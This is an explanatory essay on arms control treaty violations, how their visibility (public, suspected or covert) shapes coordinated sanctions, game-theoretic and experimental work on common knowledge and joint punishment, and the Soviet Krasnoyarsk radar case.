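# Public and hidden treaty violations, and how states coordinate sanctions in response

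## What makes a violation public, suspected or hidden

In arms control agreements, states promise to limit certain weapons or do without them. Some agreements bind two rivals, as the American and Soviet missile treaties did. Others, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, bind most of the world. States sometimes break these agreements, and no authority above them can automatically impose a penalty, so punishment has to come from other governments. It often takes the form of sanctions, which are bans on trade, arms sales or lending that one state (the sender) imposes on another (the target). A target that loses one trading partner can often turn to another, so the effect of sanctions depends heavily on whether senders act together. That may depend on what they know about the violation. Some violations are public, some are suspected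 on the basis of intelligence that other governments cannot inspect, and some stay hidden for years. Proposed treaties on the computing power used for artificial intelligence would face the same difficulty, though no such treaty is known to be in force.

### Iklé's question

In 1961, governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate concerned how to catch violators. In a *Foreign Affairs* article that year, "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé pointed out that a government that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

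*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum, lists four consequences of detection that a violating government might fear: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the treaty, and measures that go beyond restoration. By 1961 Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. He also doubted that an injured country would keep up economic sanctions when it had other policies to protect, and he thought sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one.

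Restoration leaves a cheat with little to lose. Suppose a treaty bans nuclear tests, one side tests in secret, and the other finds out and resumes its own testing. The cheat is now roughly where it would have been without a treaty, and if nobody had noticed, it would be ahead. Iklé summarised the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He therefore wanted injured states to show that they would go beyond restoration, by spending more on defence than before and accepting more intense military competition. He called this a "double sacrifice" because it hurts the punisher as well as the cheat.

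Some arithmetic, not Iklé's own, shows when cheating pays. Let G be the violator's gain if nobody notices, and p the chance of detection. If detection leads only to restoration, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G, which stays above zero unless detection is certain. Now add a penalty C that follows detection with probability q. The expected gain becomes (1 − p)G − pqC, and cheating stops paying only when qC is greater than G(1 − p)/p. With a 90 per cent chance of detection and a certain penalty, C need only exceed a ninth of G. If the penalty follows detection one time in ten, C must exceed ten-ninths of G. Better satellites raise p. The openness of the evidence mainly affects q and C, because it influences whether other states join in the penalty and how severe they make it.

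Roberts found that in the forty years since Iklé wrote, the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own procedures for handling disputes, and the UN Security Council had taken on a role that Iklé hardly foresaw. Yet Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime. This was partly a problem of evidence. Iklé had wanted proof that the public would accept as impartial, but by 2001 many American allies distrusted what Washington showed them. Roberts suspected that some of them also found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to agree to penalties.

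Distrust is not the only reason states respond weakly. Arab and other Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's, because the violator was outside their region. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the five permanent members of the Security Council agreed on what restraint they wanted, but the United States found little or no support for economic penalties. Neither country belonged to the NPT, so the tests were not a treaty violation, but the case still suggests that an undisputed act does not bring sanctions by itself.

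### Four things that "public" can mean

A violation stays hidden unless somebody observes it. Suppose a treaty bans nerve agents, and a satellite owned by a state called Arda photographs a suspicious new plant in a closed district of its neighbour, Borland. Getting even one government to this point is hard with chemical and biological weapons because, as *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019) explains, much of the equipment also has civilian uses and looks the same from a distance.

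Other governments cannot always check the evidence. Suppose Arda describes the photographs to its allies but keeps the pictures secret to avoid revealing how good its cameras are. The allies have to take Arda's word. If a commercial satellite firm then sells images of the same plant, any foreign ministry can buy them and have its own analysts examine them. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, considers full sharing of intelligence neither possible nor desirable, and sees the American display of reconnaissance photographs at the UN during the Cuban missile crisis as a rare exception. Governments can instead tip off international inspectors about a site without explaining how they know, though an unexplained tip is less convincing.

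Outside checks can also undermine an accusation. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. A UN team's investigation produced ambiguous results, and academic scientists argued that the yellow spots were honey bee droppings.

States may agree that a violation happened but not on who committed it. Suppose shells filled with nerve agent land on a village between Borland's army and a rebel force. Laboratories in several countries test the soil and agree on the chemical, but nobody can show who fired. Establishing who committed a violation is called attribution. Analysts disagreed about whether a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979 was a nuclear explosion, and those who believed it was disagreed about who was responsible.

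Finally, the violator may admit the violation. Borland's government insists for years that the plant makes pesticide, then loses an election, and its successor opens the plant and admits that the claim was false. Until a violator confesses, an innocent explanation can give doubtful governments a reason to keep doubting. Soviet officials blamed the deadly anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 on infected meat, and Ifft recalls that some people in the West believed this. A state may also admit a violation before there is any public proof, as Libya did when it reported its own secret nuclear weapons programme in 2003.

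A publicly verifiable violation is a breach whose evidence any interested government can check for itself, without trusting the accuser. The violator need not confess. A suspected violation is one alleged on evidence that is secret, partial or disputed. A covert violation is one the violator hides, whether no government discovers it or only some do. A single breach can go from covert to suspected to publicly verifiable as evidence comes out. Some governments, however, may be unable to check technical evidence themselves. Ifft asks how a country like Bolivia is supposed to judge technical claims about activities in Iran, and in practice many smaller states rely on an international body to do it.

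What governments know about one another's knowledge is a separate matter. If Arda has seen the plant but doesn't know whether anyone else has, its knowledge is private. If two of its allies have each quietly bought the commercial images, all three governments know about the plant, but none can be sure what the others know. This is shared knowledge. If Arda's ambassador shows the picture at an open meeting with the allies present, the plant's existence becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Game theorists have reasons to think that moving from shared to common knowledge helps states punish violations together.

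Whether a violation is public, suspected or hidden depends partly on how official data is handled. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, publishes information on reactors. The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban sends its readings to member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may keep secret even the name of a country that has declared a stockpile.

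### Who decides that a state has broken its word

Monitoring means gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification means judging from those data whether the state complies. Ifft, a former State Department official, stresses that governments make this judgement at the political level. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, similarly argues that a satellite photograph or an odd seismic trace can identify suspicious activity, but that assessing the activity is far more subjective.

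Washington and Moscow monitored the treaties between them almost entirely by themselves. According to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), they relied on their own satellites and remote sensors and later added data exchanges and on-site inspections. Inspectors under such treaties could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation".

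In treaties with many members, an international staff does more of the work, and a committee of governments decides whether a state has broken the rules. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes this process for nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to keep civilian material out of weapons. Inspectors report to the IAEA's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which makes a formal finding. According to VCDNP (2023), a Vienna research centre, the board should then call on the state to correct the violation and must report the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Under the IAEA Statute, each board member has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting decides most questions.

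A vote of this kind follows diplomacy as well as evidence. VCDNP (2022) counted only six cases of safeguards non-compliance. The agency had also dealt with breaches by Egypt and South Korea, but Revill and colleagues note that the term "non-compliance" did not appear in those cases. Iran shows how long the process can take. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance over failures going back to 2019 (IAEA, 2026). Board members had deliberated for years beforehand, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026), and even then they put off reporting the matter to the Security Council. The board voted to report it only on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding.

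### How governments coordinate penalties

Security Council sanctions have the widest reach because they bind every UN member. Under the UN Charter, a sanctions resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. Revill and colleagues write that political division has often kept the Council from enforcing weapons treaties, especially when the accused is a permanent member or a close ally of one. The September 2026 resolution on Iran passed the IAEA board by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions, with Russia and China voting against. Gauquelin and Zappei (2026), in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, reported that observers therefore saw the referral as largely symbolic.

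States that cannot get a resolution can form a coalition, as the European Union's members do when they adopt joint sanctions, or coordinate their export controls through a body such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A single state can also act alone. International law permits countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that a state takes in response to another's breach. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, gives the example of an air services dispute in which the United States refused landing rights to French aircraft and a tribunal upheld its right to respond. Countermeasures are less certain to be lawful under arms control treaties. Dunworth adds that they may be politically difficult without independent or credible confirmation of the breach, so weak evidence can limit a state's freedom to act even when no veto can block it.

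Coordination has four parts that can be compared from case to case:

- The number of senders, meaning governments that impose penalties of their own or carry out joint ones. A vote to condemn does not count.
- Speed, from the date when the evidence reached other governments to the first joint penalty. The date of the violation itself may be much earlier.
- Severity, from the expulsion of a few diplomats or a freeze on named officials' assets up to a ban on most trade.
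- Duration, for as long as senders really apply the penalties.

The sanctions on Iraq were still formally in place in 2001, when Roberts described defectors steadily wearing down the country's isolation.

None of the four assesses whether sanctions worked. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, compared responses to German, Soviet, Iraqi and North Korean violations and found only one success, the purely bilateral case in which the United States pressed the Soviet Union to dismantle an illegal radar. They doubt that America's allies would have held out as long if those allies had been parties to the treaty, so a large coalition may respond more slowly and weakly than one determined government.

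### Why open and hidden breaches are hard to compare

Comparing the number of sanctions after open violations with the number after suspected ones can't reliably show how publicity affects sanctions, because violators choose which violations to hide and governments choose which to reveal.

A state with a friend on the Security Council has less reason to conceal a breach. If it cheats openly and the friend vetoes sanctions, publicity will seem to have had no effect, even though the friend's protection explains both the openness and the lack of punishment. Conversely, a government with secret evidence may wait to publish it until partners are ready to act, and publicity will then seem to have produced a coalition that already existed. The government may also never publish, sometimes because it worries that exposing a breach will weaken the rule, an effect that Dunworth notes from the work of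 Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson. Seriousness also makes the effect of publicity harder to isolate, because a nuclear explosion is both harder to hide and more frightening than a late declaration.

The historical record is also lopsided because it omits violations that nobody ever found. Koch and colleagues chose cases in which the violation was no longer disputed, and they concede that critics might call the sample skewed, since every case involves non-compliance. They also note that hiding a violation, or making it look ambiguous, may be easier than finding one.

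These biases distort the evidence in different ways, so no simple correction removes them. Cases in which the evidence changed while the violator and the treaty stayed the same are more informative, such as a government that was suspected for years and then exposed by inspectors or its own confession. Even in these cases, other conditions change over the same period. Support for pressure on Iraq weakened during the 1990s as some permanent members of the Security Council looked forward to renewed oil trade, regardless of what inspectors were finding.

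## Why common knowledge should help states punish together

A government that joins sanctions loses trade immediately, and it does so for nothing if too few others join. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show how much a government's choice depends on what it thinks other governments know.

### A sanctioning game

Suppose five governments are considering sanctions against a state that has broken a treaty, and the sanctions work only if all five join. If all five join, each gains 3 after subtracting the cost of lost trade. A government that joins loses 2 if the sanctions fail, and one that stays out gets 0. The numbers are illustrative, and only the ratio of gain to loss affects the decision.

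Let P be the chance that the other four all join. A government that joins has an expected payoff of 3P − 2(1 − P), or 5P − 2, which is above zero only when P exceeds 0.4. For any gain a and loss b, the threshold is b/(a + b), so a government facing a larger loss must be more confident that the others will join.

Suppose that the breach has happened and that each government's intelligence service has a 0.8 chance of detecting it, independently of the others. Governments keep their findings to themselves, and each plans to join only if it has evidence. A government with evidence puts the chance that the other four also have it at 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 0.41. That is just enough to make joining worthwhile, with an average gain of 0.05. If the chance of detection is 0.75, the figure drops to 0.32. Joining then loses 0.42 on average, so even governments with evidence stay out and nobody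 joins. In 24 per cent of cases all five governments have the evidence and still do nothing, because none of them knows that the others have it too.

Suppose instead that an international inspectorate has the same 0.75 chance of detecting the breach and presents its evidence at a meeting that all five governments attend. Each government can see that the other four have the evidence. If they all plan to act on such a report, joining is worth the full 3, and sanctions follow in 75 per cent of cases instead of none. With a detection chance of 0.8, a public report leads to sanctions 80 per cent of the time, while private evidence leads all five to join only 33 per cent of the time. The inspectorate detects breaches no more reliably than any one of the intelligence services, so the improvement comes from the governments learning of the breach together.

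Large coalitions need publicity more than small ones. If each service has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a violation, adding a sixth government lowers the chance that the other five all have evidence to 33 per cent, and the sanctions collapse. Each service would need a detection chance above 40 per cent in a coalition of two, above 90 per cent in a coalition of ten, and above 96 per cent in a coalition of 27, the size of the European Union.

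Coordination is this difficult partly because the game requires every government to join. If any four of the five were enough, a government with evidence and a detection chance of 0.75 would have a 74 per cent chance that at least three of the others also had evidence, and private evidence would be enough. Private evidence is least useful when a single abstainer can ruin the sanctions, for example by selling the target everything that the others withhold. The calculation also assumes that the intelligence services work independently. Close allies often share sources, so one that detects a breach has more reason to think that its partners have detected it too.

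### Why private messages may not be enough

Governments can also talk to each other. Arda, the imaginary state with the satellite photograph, could send a private message to an ally called Delmark. Arda would then want to know that the message had arrived, Delmark would want to know that its confirmation had arrived, and so on.

No number of confirmations makes joint action perfectly safe. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2025) give a short proof in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*. Suppose some number of delivered messages did make it safe, and take the smallest such number. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived. If it did not, only the earlier messages got through, and those were too few. The sender therefore cannot safely act, which contradicts the assumption. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, conclude more generally that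 perfect coordination requires common knowledge.

Governments take risks, though, and might act without being certain that others will join them. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that under some payoffs this risk is not worth taking. His two players have computers that exchange confirmations automatically until a message gets lost. In a version about sanctions, there is a 50 per cent chance of a breach, which only Arda can observe. If there is one, Arda's computer alerts Delmark's, which confirms, and Arda's confirms the confirmation. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. Each government sees only how many messages its own computer has sent and received. Joint sanctions after a breach are worth 3 to each government, but a government that acts alone now loses 4, so each needs a 57 per cent chance that the other will act. Sanctioning an innocent state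 is always a mistake.

The reasoning starts from the bottom:

1. If Delmark receives nothing, it is 99 per cent sure that there was no breach, and it stays out.
2. If Arda sends an alert and hears nothing back, either the alert got lost or Delmark's reply did. The alert is slightly more likely to be the lost one, because the reply could get lost only if the alert had arrived. Arda therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that Delmark received nothing and will stay out. The chance that Delmark acts is below 50 per cent, so Arda stays out as well.
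3. If Delmark receives the alert, replies and hears nothing more, it thinks it slightly more likely than not that its reply got lost. In that case Arda is staying out, for the reason in step 2, and so Delmark does too.

The same argument applies after each further message. Even after fifty confirmations, neither government acts, although both know about the breach and each knows a great deal about what the other knows.

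This result holds only when a government loses more by acting alone than it gains by acting together. With the original payoffs of 3 and −2, Arda needs only a 40 per cent chance that Delmark will act. After one unanswered alert that chance is almost 50 per cent, so the two governments can agree to act as soon as a single message gets through. The result also assumes that each government is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on, which is demanding for real ministries.

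Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, showed that coordination can still fail when more than two players hold public meetings but never all meet together. Diplomacy through bilateral visits and small-group consultations has this form. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a 2003 paper, adds a mediator who informs both players symmetrically. The players can then coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding action, provided that messages rarely fail. An inspectorate that sends the same report to every member at once is roughly this kind of mediator.

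### When nearly common belief is enough

Real governments never have perfect common knowledge. A minister may miss a meeting, or an embassy may misreport it. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) offers a way to measure how close a group comes. A breach is common p-belief if everyone assigns it a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. When p is close to 1, players can do almost everything they could with common knowledge.

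It is enough to find an event that reveals the breach and to which everyone assigns a probability of at least p whenever it happens, so nobody has to check the endless list. Suppose an inspectorate publishes a report and each of the five governments has an independent 95 per cent chance of reading it and finding it convincing. Let the event be that all five are convinced. When it happens, each government assigns a probability of 0.95 to the fourth power, about 0.81, to the other four being convinced. The breach is therefore common 0.81-belief, well above the 0.4 that the sanctioning game requires.

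In the example with private evidence, the corresponding figures were 0.41 and 0.32. In the electronic mail game, p never rises above one half, no matter how many confirmations get through, because whoever sent the last message thinks it is slightly more likely to have been lost than not. Many rounds of private reassurance can therefore leave governments further from common knowledge than one imperfect public announcement does.

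Publishing a report helps much less if governments doubt it. If each has only a 75 per cent chance of finding the evidence convincing, the figure falls back to 0.32, even though every government has read the report and knows that the others have. Evidence that any government can check for itself both convinces each government and lets each expect that the others are convinced.

### Punishment over many years

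Treaties last for years, so governments can respond later to what others do now. Game theorists model this as a repeated game, in which players keep cooperating because they expect others to punish them if they stop. They distinguish public monitoring, in which all players see the same signal of what happened, from private monitoring, in which each player sees its own signal. Either kind of signal may be wrong.

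Suppose five governments are all complying and monitoring produces a false alarm in 5 per cent of periods. Under public monitoring, all five see the alarm, start an agreed penalty together and end it together. The penalty is a mistake, but every government knows who is punishing whom. If each government has its own monitoring system with the same error rate, then in about 23 per cent of periods only some governments see an alarm. A government that responds with a trade ban looks like a violator to those that saw no alarm, and they may punish it in turn.

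Private monitoring also makes governments less willing to punish. A government that expects everyone to comply will tend to dismiss a bad signal as an error. But if every government does this, the threat that kept everyone compliant disappears. Before anyone acts, governments can reduce the problem by announcing what they have seen, although one that would rather avoid sanctions has a reason to keep quiet.

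### What publicity leaves unsolved

Even when a breach is common knowledge, all five governments may stay out. If each expects the others to do nothing, each would lose 2 by joining and nothing by staying out, so no government gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. The sanctioning game with a public report has two equilibria, one in which all five governments impose sanctions and one in which none does, and the report does not determine which occurs.

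Doubts about political will can prevent joint punishment just as doubts about evidence can. Suppose all five governments have seen the proof, but each thinks every other government has only a 75 per cent chance of joining, independently of the rest. The chance that all four others join is again 0.32, so nobody acts. To justify joining, a government needs to be about 80 per cent confident that each of the others will join. Governments could raise this confidence by agreeing in advance that a particular finding triggers a particular penalty, because each would then know what the others had promised to do.

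So far each government has wanted to join if the others did, but it may instead prefer that the others bear the cost. Suppose each government that joins loses 2 in trade and gives a benefit of 1 to each of the five, including itself and any that stay out. If all five join, each still gets 3, but a government that stays out while the other four join now gets 4.

| Number of others that join | Original game: join | Original game: stay out | Shared benefits: join | Shared benefits: stay out |
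|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

When the benefits of punishment are shared, a government gets 1 more by staying out, whatever the others do. A public report doesn't prevent this free-riding because it doesn't change the payoffs. Every government knows about the breach, knows that the others know, and leaves the punishment to them. Each of the five gets 0, when each would have gotten 3 if all had punished.

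Publicizing which states join the sanctions could help more than publicizing the violation. If governments can see which states kept trading with the target and impose a penalty greater than 1 on each of them, joining becomes the better choice in every row. But imposing that penalty also burdens the governments that do it, so they can free-ride by leaving it to others.

Real sanctions usually combine both structures. A financial embargo with one large gap may achieve nothing, which resembles the original game. A ban on arms sales may weaken the target a little more with each country that joins, which is closer to the version with shared benefits. Public proof should therefore matter more for the embargo than for the arms ban.

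### Experiments on common knowledge

Psychologists have tested whether people respond to common knowledge as the theory predicts. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) gave participants a choice between a certain profit from working alone and a larger profit if both they and a partner chose to work together. In one version, participants imagined being bakers who could make dinner rolls for a small profit or hot dog buns for a larger one. The buns would pay off only if the butcher made hot dogs, and the butcher would do that only if the price was high.

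The experimenters varied how they delivered the news of a high price. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports the results in its account of a talk that Steven Pinker, one of the researchers, gave to the association in 2016. When a messenger told the baker but not the butcher, about 10 per cent of participants took the risk. The share rose to just under half when the messenger told both and the baker knew something about what the butcher had heard, and to about 90 per cent when a loudspeaker announced the price to both. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, the whole project consisted of four experiments with 1,033 people.

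The jump from just under half to 90 per cent supports the idea that people treat public news differently from news that each person happens to have. But the results do not fully match the theory. Bolander and colleagues point out that attempts to coordinate did not vary with the payoffs, whereas in the sanctioning game the payoffs set the threshold.

The experimenters also made the bakers' task easier by telling them exactly who knew what. Bolander and colleagues made people work this out for themselves. In their game, two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to meet for coffee in the canteen, but only if both arrive before 9:00. Going to the canteen alone brings a heavy penalty, and going to their offices is slightly less rewarding than meeting for coffee.

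Someone who arrives at 8:50 cannot tell whether the other person will come at 8:40 or 9:00, so the office is the safer choice. Someone who arrives at 8:40 must therefore consider that the other person may arrive at 8:50 and choose the office. The same reasoning applies to each earlier arrival, back to the earliest bus. The two can rule out a mismatch only if both always go to the office. The game was played by 680 people recruited online, who each started with $10. Two players who always chose the office with full confidence would each have kept $9.80, but the average player kept $2.36, and more than half lost everything.

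In the main experiments, which had 802 participants, roughly 90 per cent of those who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. When asked at what time the canteen would be safe, fewer than 4 per cent correctly answered that no such time exists. People with a little shared knowledge behaved as if they had common knowledge. Allied governments might make the same mistake after private consultations, and one could announce sanctions believing that the others were sure to follow. The same tendency could also lead governments to form a coalition when stricter reasoning would have stopped them all from acting.

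In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) studied how people recognise common knowledge, given that nobody can think through an endless chain of beliefs. In their first study, participants read short stories about Edward and Sally. In one version, the two were gardening together when a car crashed in front of them. In others, Sally heard about the crash by telephone and learned that Edward had seen it, and Edward either did or did not find out about the call. Participants then rated how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs. Some beliefs were only about the crash, while others had two layers ("Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash"), four or six.

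When both characters had watched the crash together, participants were 87.7 per cent certain that Edward believed it had happened. Their certainty fell to 76.2 per cent for two layers of belief, then only slightly further, to 74.1 per cent for four and 72.5 per cent for six. This suggests that they inferred from the openness of the event that any number of layers was justified, rather than working through the layers one at a time. The researchers also showed them a nearly unreadable sentence with 18 layers and asked whether Edward would have reason to believe it. After a public event, 63.3 per cent said yes, while 23.3 per cent wrongly said yes when only one character knew about the other's knowledge.

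A second study used cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee. In the public version, the guards could see each other watching, and 89.5 per cent of participants accepted the 18-layer belief. When bookshelves hid the guards from each other, 17.5 per cent still accepted it. De Freitas and colleagues found that people lose track of layered beliefs and replace them with simpler ones, and that they mistake limited knowledge for common knowledge. Two of the three researchers made the second error while designing the study, until the third noticed. The samples were small, at 69 and 59 people before exclusions, and participants judged what fictional characters believed but did not have to coordinate with anyone.

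### Experiments on joint punishment

None of these experiments involved punishment, but *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions* (Molleman, Kölle and colleagues, 2019) reports two large experiments that did, with 4,320 participants in total. Participants in groups of three chose whether to contribute to a common benefit or keep more for themselves. Two of them then learned what the third had done, and each could pay 1 unit to take 3 units from that person. Each also said whether they would punish if the other did, and whether they would if the other did not.

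In the first experiment, most potential punishers (78.9 per cent) declined to punish whether or not the other person did. Among the 584 people across both experiments who punished in at least one situation, 43 per cent did so only if the other person did too, 32 per cent did so regardless, and 25 per cent did so only if the other person did not. Those who punished only when the other person did made up about one in ten of all potential punishers in the first experiment. Overall, the punishment rate rose from 11.1 to 15.5 per cent when the other person punished.

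People who punished only when the other punisher did too did not need a partner for their punishment to work, since a second punisher simply doubled the target's loss. In the follow-up questionnaire, they agreed somewhat more than other punishers that they did not want to earn less than the other punisher or let that person down. Fairness between punishers may therefore matter to people even when sanctions would work without a full coalition. But both punishers always knew what the target had done, so the experiments do not show how publicity affects punishment.

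Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, studied free-riding among outsiders, whose position is closer to that of states that a breach does not directly harm. They recruited 516 people at universities in Newcastle, England, and Sonipat, India. Two players each decided whether to send the other 16 points, which the experimenters tripled. A player did best by keeping the points while the partner sent theirs. In one version, a single observer could then pay to punish the players. In another, three observers could do so, and in a third, the three observers could also punish one another.

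In Newcastle, each observer punished betrayal less often and less severely when two other observers were present, but total punishment still rose because there were three of them. With a single observer, players who betrayed a cooperative partner kept 76 points on average, compared with 70 for players who cooperated with each other, so betrayal left a player better off. With three observers, the figures were 66 and 68, which was not a statistically significant difference. When observers could also punish each other, the figures were 58 and 64, so betrayal left a player worse off. In that version, when one observer punished a betrayal less than another did, the other penalised them in 55 per cent of cases.

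These results match the game with shared benefits fairly well. Adding enforcers leads to some free-riding, and penalties for shirking reduce it. But the pattern did not hold in Sonipat, where observers punished less overall, the number of observers had no detectable effect, and betrayal remained profitable even when observers could punish one another.

### From individuals to governments

The threshold calculation carries over to governments most easily, because it depends on gains and losses, not psychology. A foreign ministry that stands to lose a lot by acting alone has the same reason to wait for others as a baker or a hiker. The laboratory percentages do not carry over, because participants were mostly strangers who met once, could not talk and risked a few dollars. Governments have embassies and analysts, and they can ask one another directly whether they will join. They can also call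 a meeting to make something common knowledge. These advantages should protect them from some of the mistakes people made in the canteen game, though small groups of leaders still make the final decisions and may overestimate how much their allies know.

The targets in these experiments also could not retaliate, whereas a state under sanctions can cut off gas supplies or expel companies. Molleman and colleagues suggest that punishing as a group reduces this risk for each member, so governments may have a stronger reason than laboratory participants to wait for others to join them. Governments are also less equal in power than the participants were. One very large economy may be able to hurt the target alone, which removes the coordination problem and lets smaller states free-ride. Kamei and colleagues suggest that a country that fails to punish a broken agreement could face diplomatic isolation,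 but a powerful country or an indispensable ally has less to fear from this than the observers in their experiment had from one another.

Participants also had no reason to dispute the facts, so when the loudspeaker announced the price of hot dogs, the baker and the butcher both believed it. But governments may dispute evidence because it suits them to do so, as Roberts suspected some American allies did. In that case, a public accusation makes it common knowledge that someone has alleged a breach, but governments remain unsure whether the others accept that it occurred.

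## Soviet and Russian breaches: a radar, a germ-weapons programme and a missile

In the 1980s the Soviet Union was breaking two arms control treaties. In Siberia it was building a radar where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty forbade one, and American satellites photographed it. A network of supposedly civilian Soviet laboratories was also turning anthrax and other diseases into weapons, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Western governments had little more than suspicions about the laboratories until one of the directors defected in 1989. Largely the same leaders were responsible for both breaches, so comparing the two is unusually useful for seeing how visibility affects the response. Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, three decades after the radar, was less visible than the radar but more visible than the laboratories, because the United States had evidence of a breach and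 released it in stages.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. A country can stockpile interceptors in secret and deploy them fairly quickly, but the large radars that would guide them take about five to seven years to build and are impossible to hide. The treaty therefore allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, where they could detect incoming missiles but could not track them overhead and guide interceptors to them.

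Former Soviet officials say planners first chose a legal site at Norilsk, where building on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive. The planners then moved the radar to Krasnoyarsk, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. According to Koch and colleagues, Moscow expected the Americans to find it quickly and treat it as a technical violation, which was the kind of cheating Iklé had worried about.

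American satellites found the site in July 1983, probably at least a year after work began. On 5 August, in *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), the Heritage Foundation described the satellite photographs and complained that the Reagan administration was keeping quiet. A few months after the discovery, American delegates raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two countries privately discussed compliance with the treaty. The Soviet delegates replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and that nobody could judge its compliance until it was running. Reagan told Congress in a January 1984 report that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and in his next report, in February 1985, he dropped the "almost certainly".

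Anyone with a photograph and a map could check the Soviet claim that the radar tracked satellites, because a satellite-tracking radar points upward and this one faced the horizon. Soviet officials knew this. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee defence official, wrote in an internal note, since published in translation by the National Security Archive, that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov then got permission to take members of the US Congress and journalists to the site in September 1987. They took more than 1,000 photographs without interference. The visitors concluded that the radar was meant for early warning and was suited neither to space tracking nor to directing a missile battle.

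By then other governments could see that the radar was in the wrong place, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. Pentagon officials thought the site was ideal for managing a nationwide defence, but a secret CIA report of June 1986 concluded that the radar was mainly meant to close the last gap in Soviet early warning. American teams briefed allies in NATO and East Asia, as well as China and Australia. Koch and colleagues write that the NATO allies accepted that the radar was illegal but were unimpressed by the argument that Moscow was preparing to defend its whole territory. They may also have wondered about Washington's motives. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) points out that the accusation became public shortly after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a national missile defence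 that was itself incompatible with the treaty.

Publicity had resolved the allies' doubts about the facts, but a misplaced radar still did not seem worth a trade war. Koch and colleagues found no evidence that even Washington considered economic sanctions. In May 1986 Reagan announced that he would continue his missile programmes and stop observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified arms treaty, but he presented these steps as a response to Soviet violations in general.

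Washington did penalise the Soviet Union for the radar by refusing to sign new treaties, but it applied this penalty unevenly. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements an "essential prerequisite" for future ones. Nine months later he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty while the radar was still standing. The administration then made compliance a condition of START, the treaty on long-range missiles and bombers that it was still negotiating.

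Five years after the radar's discovery, the United States still had no penalty ready. In *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, a White House paper of July 1988, Powell told Reagan that his advisers were split over declaring the radar a "material breach", a legal finding that would allow the United States to suspend the treaty in whole or in part. The House of Representatives had unanimously endorsed the finding of a violation the year before, and twenty senators were now urging Reagan to go further. Yet no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and opponents of the declaration warned that making it and then doing nothing would look weak.

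Even an unfinished threat seems to have had some effect. Later that month Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet arms control official, offered to scrap the radar while still denying that it was a violation. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* suggested that the talk of a material breach had prompted him. In August Karpov privately told his American counterpart that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong place, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The formal treaty review still ended without agreement, and Washington declared new arms agreements "impossible" until the radar was gone.

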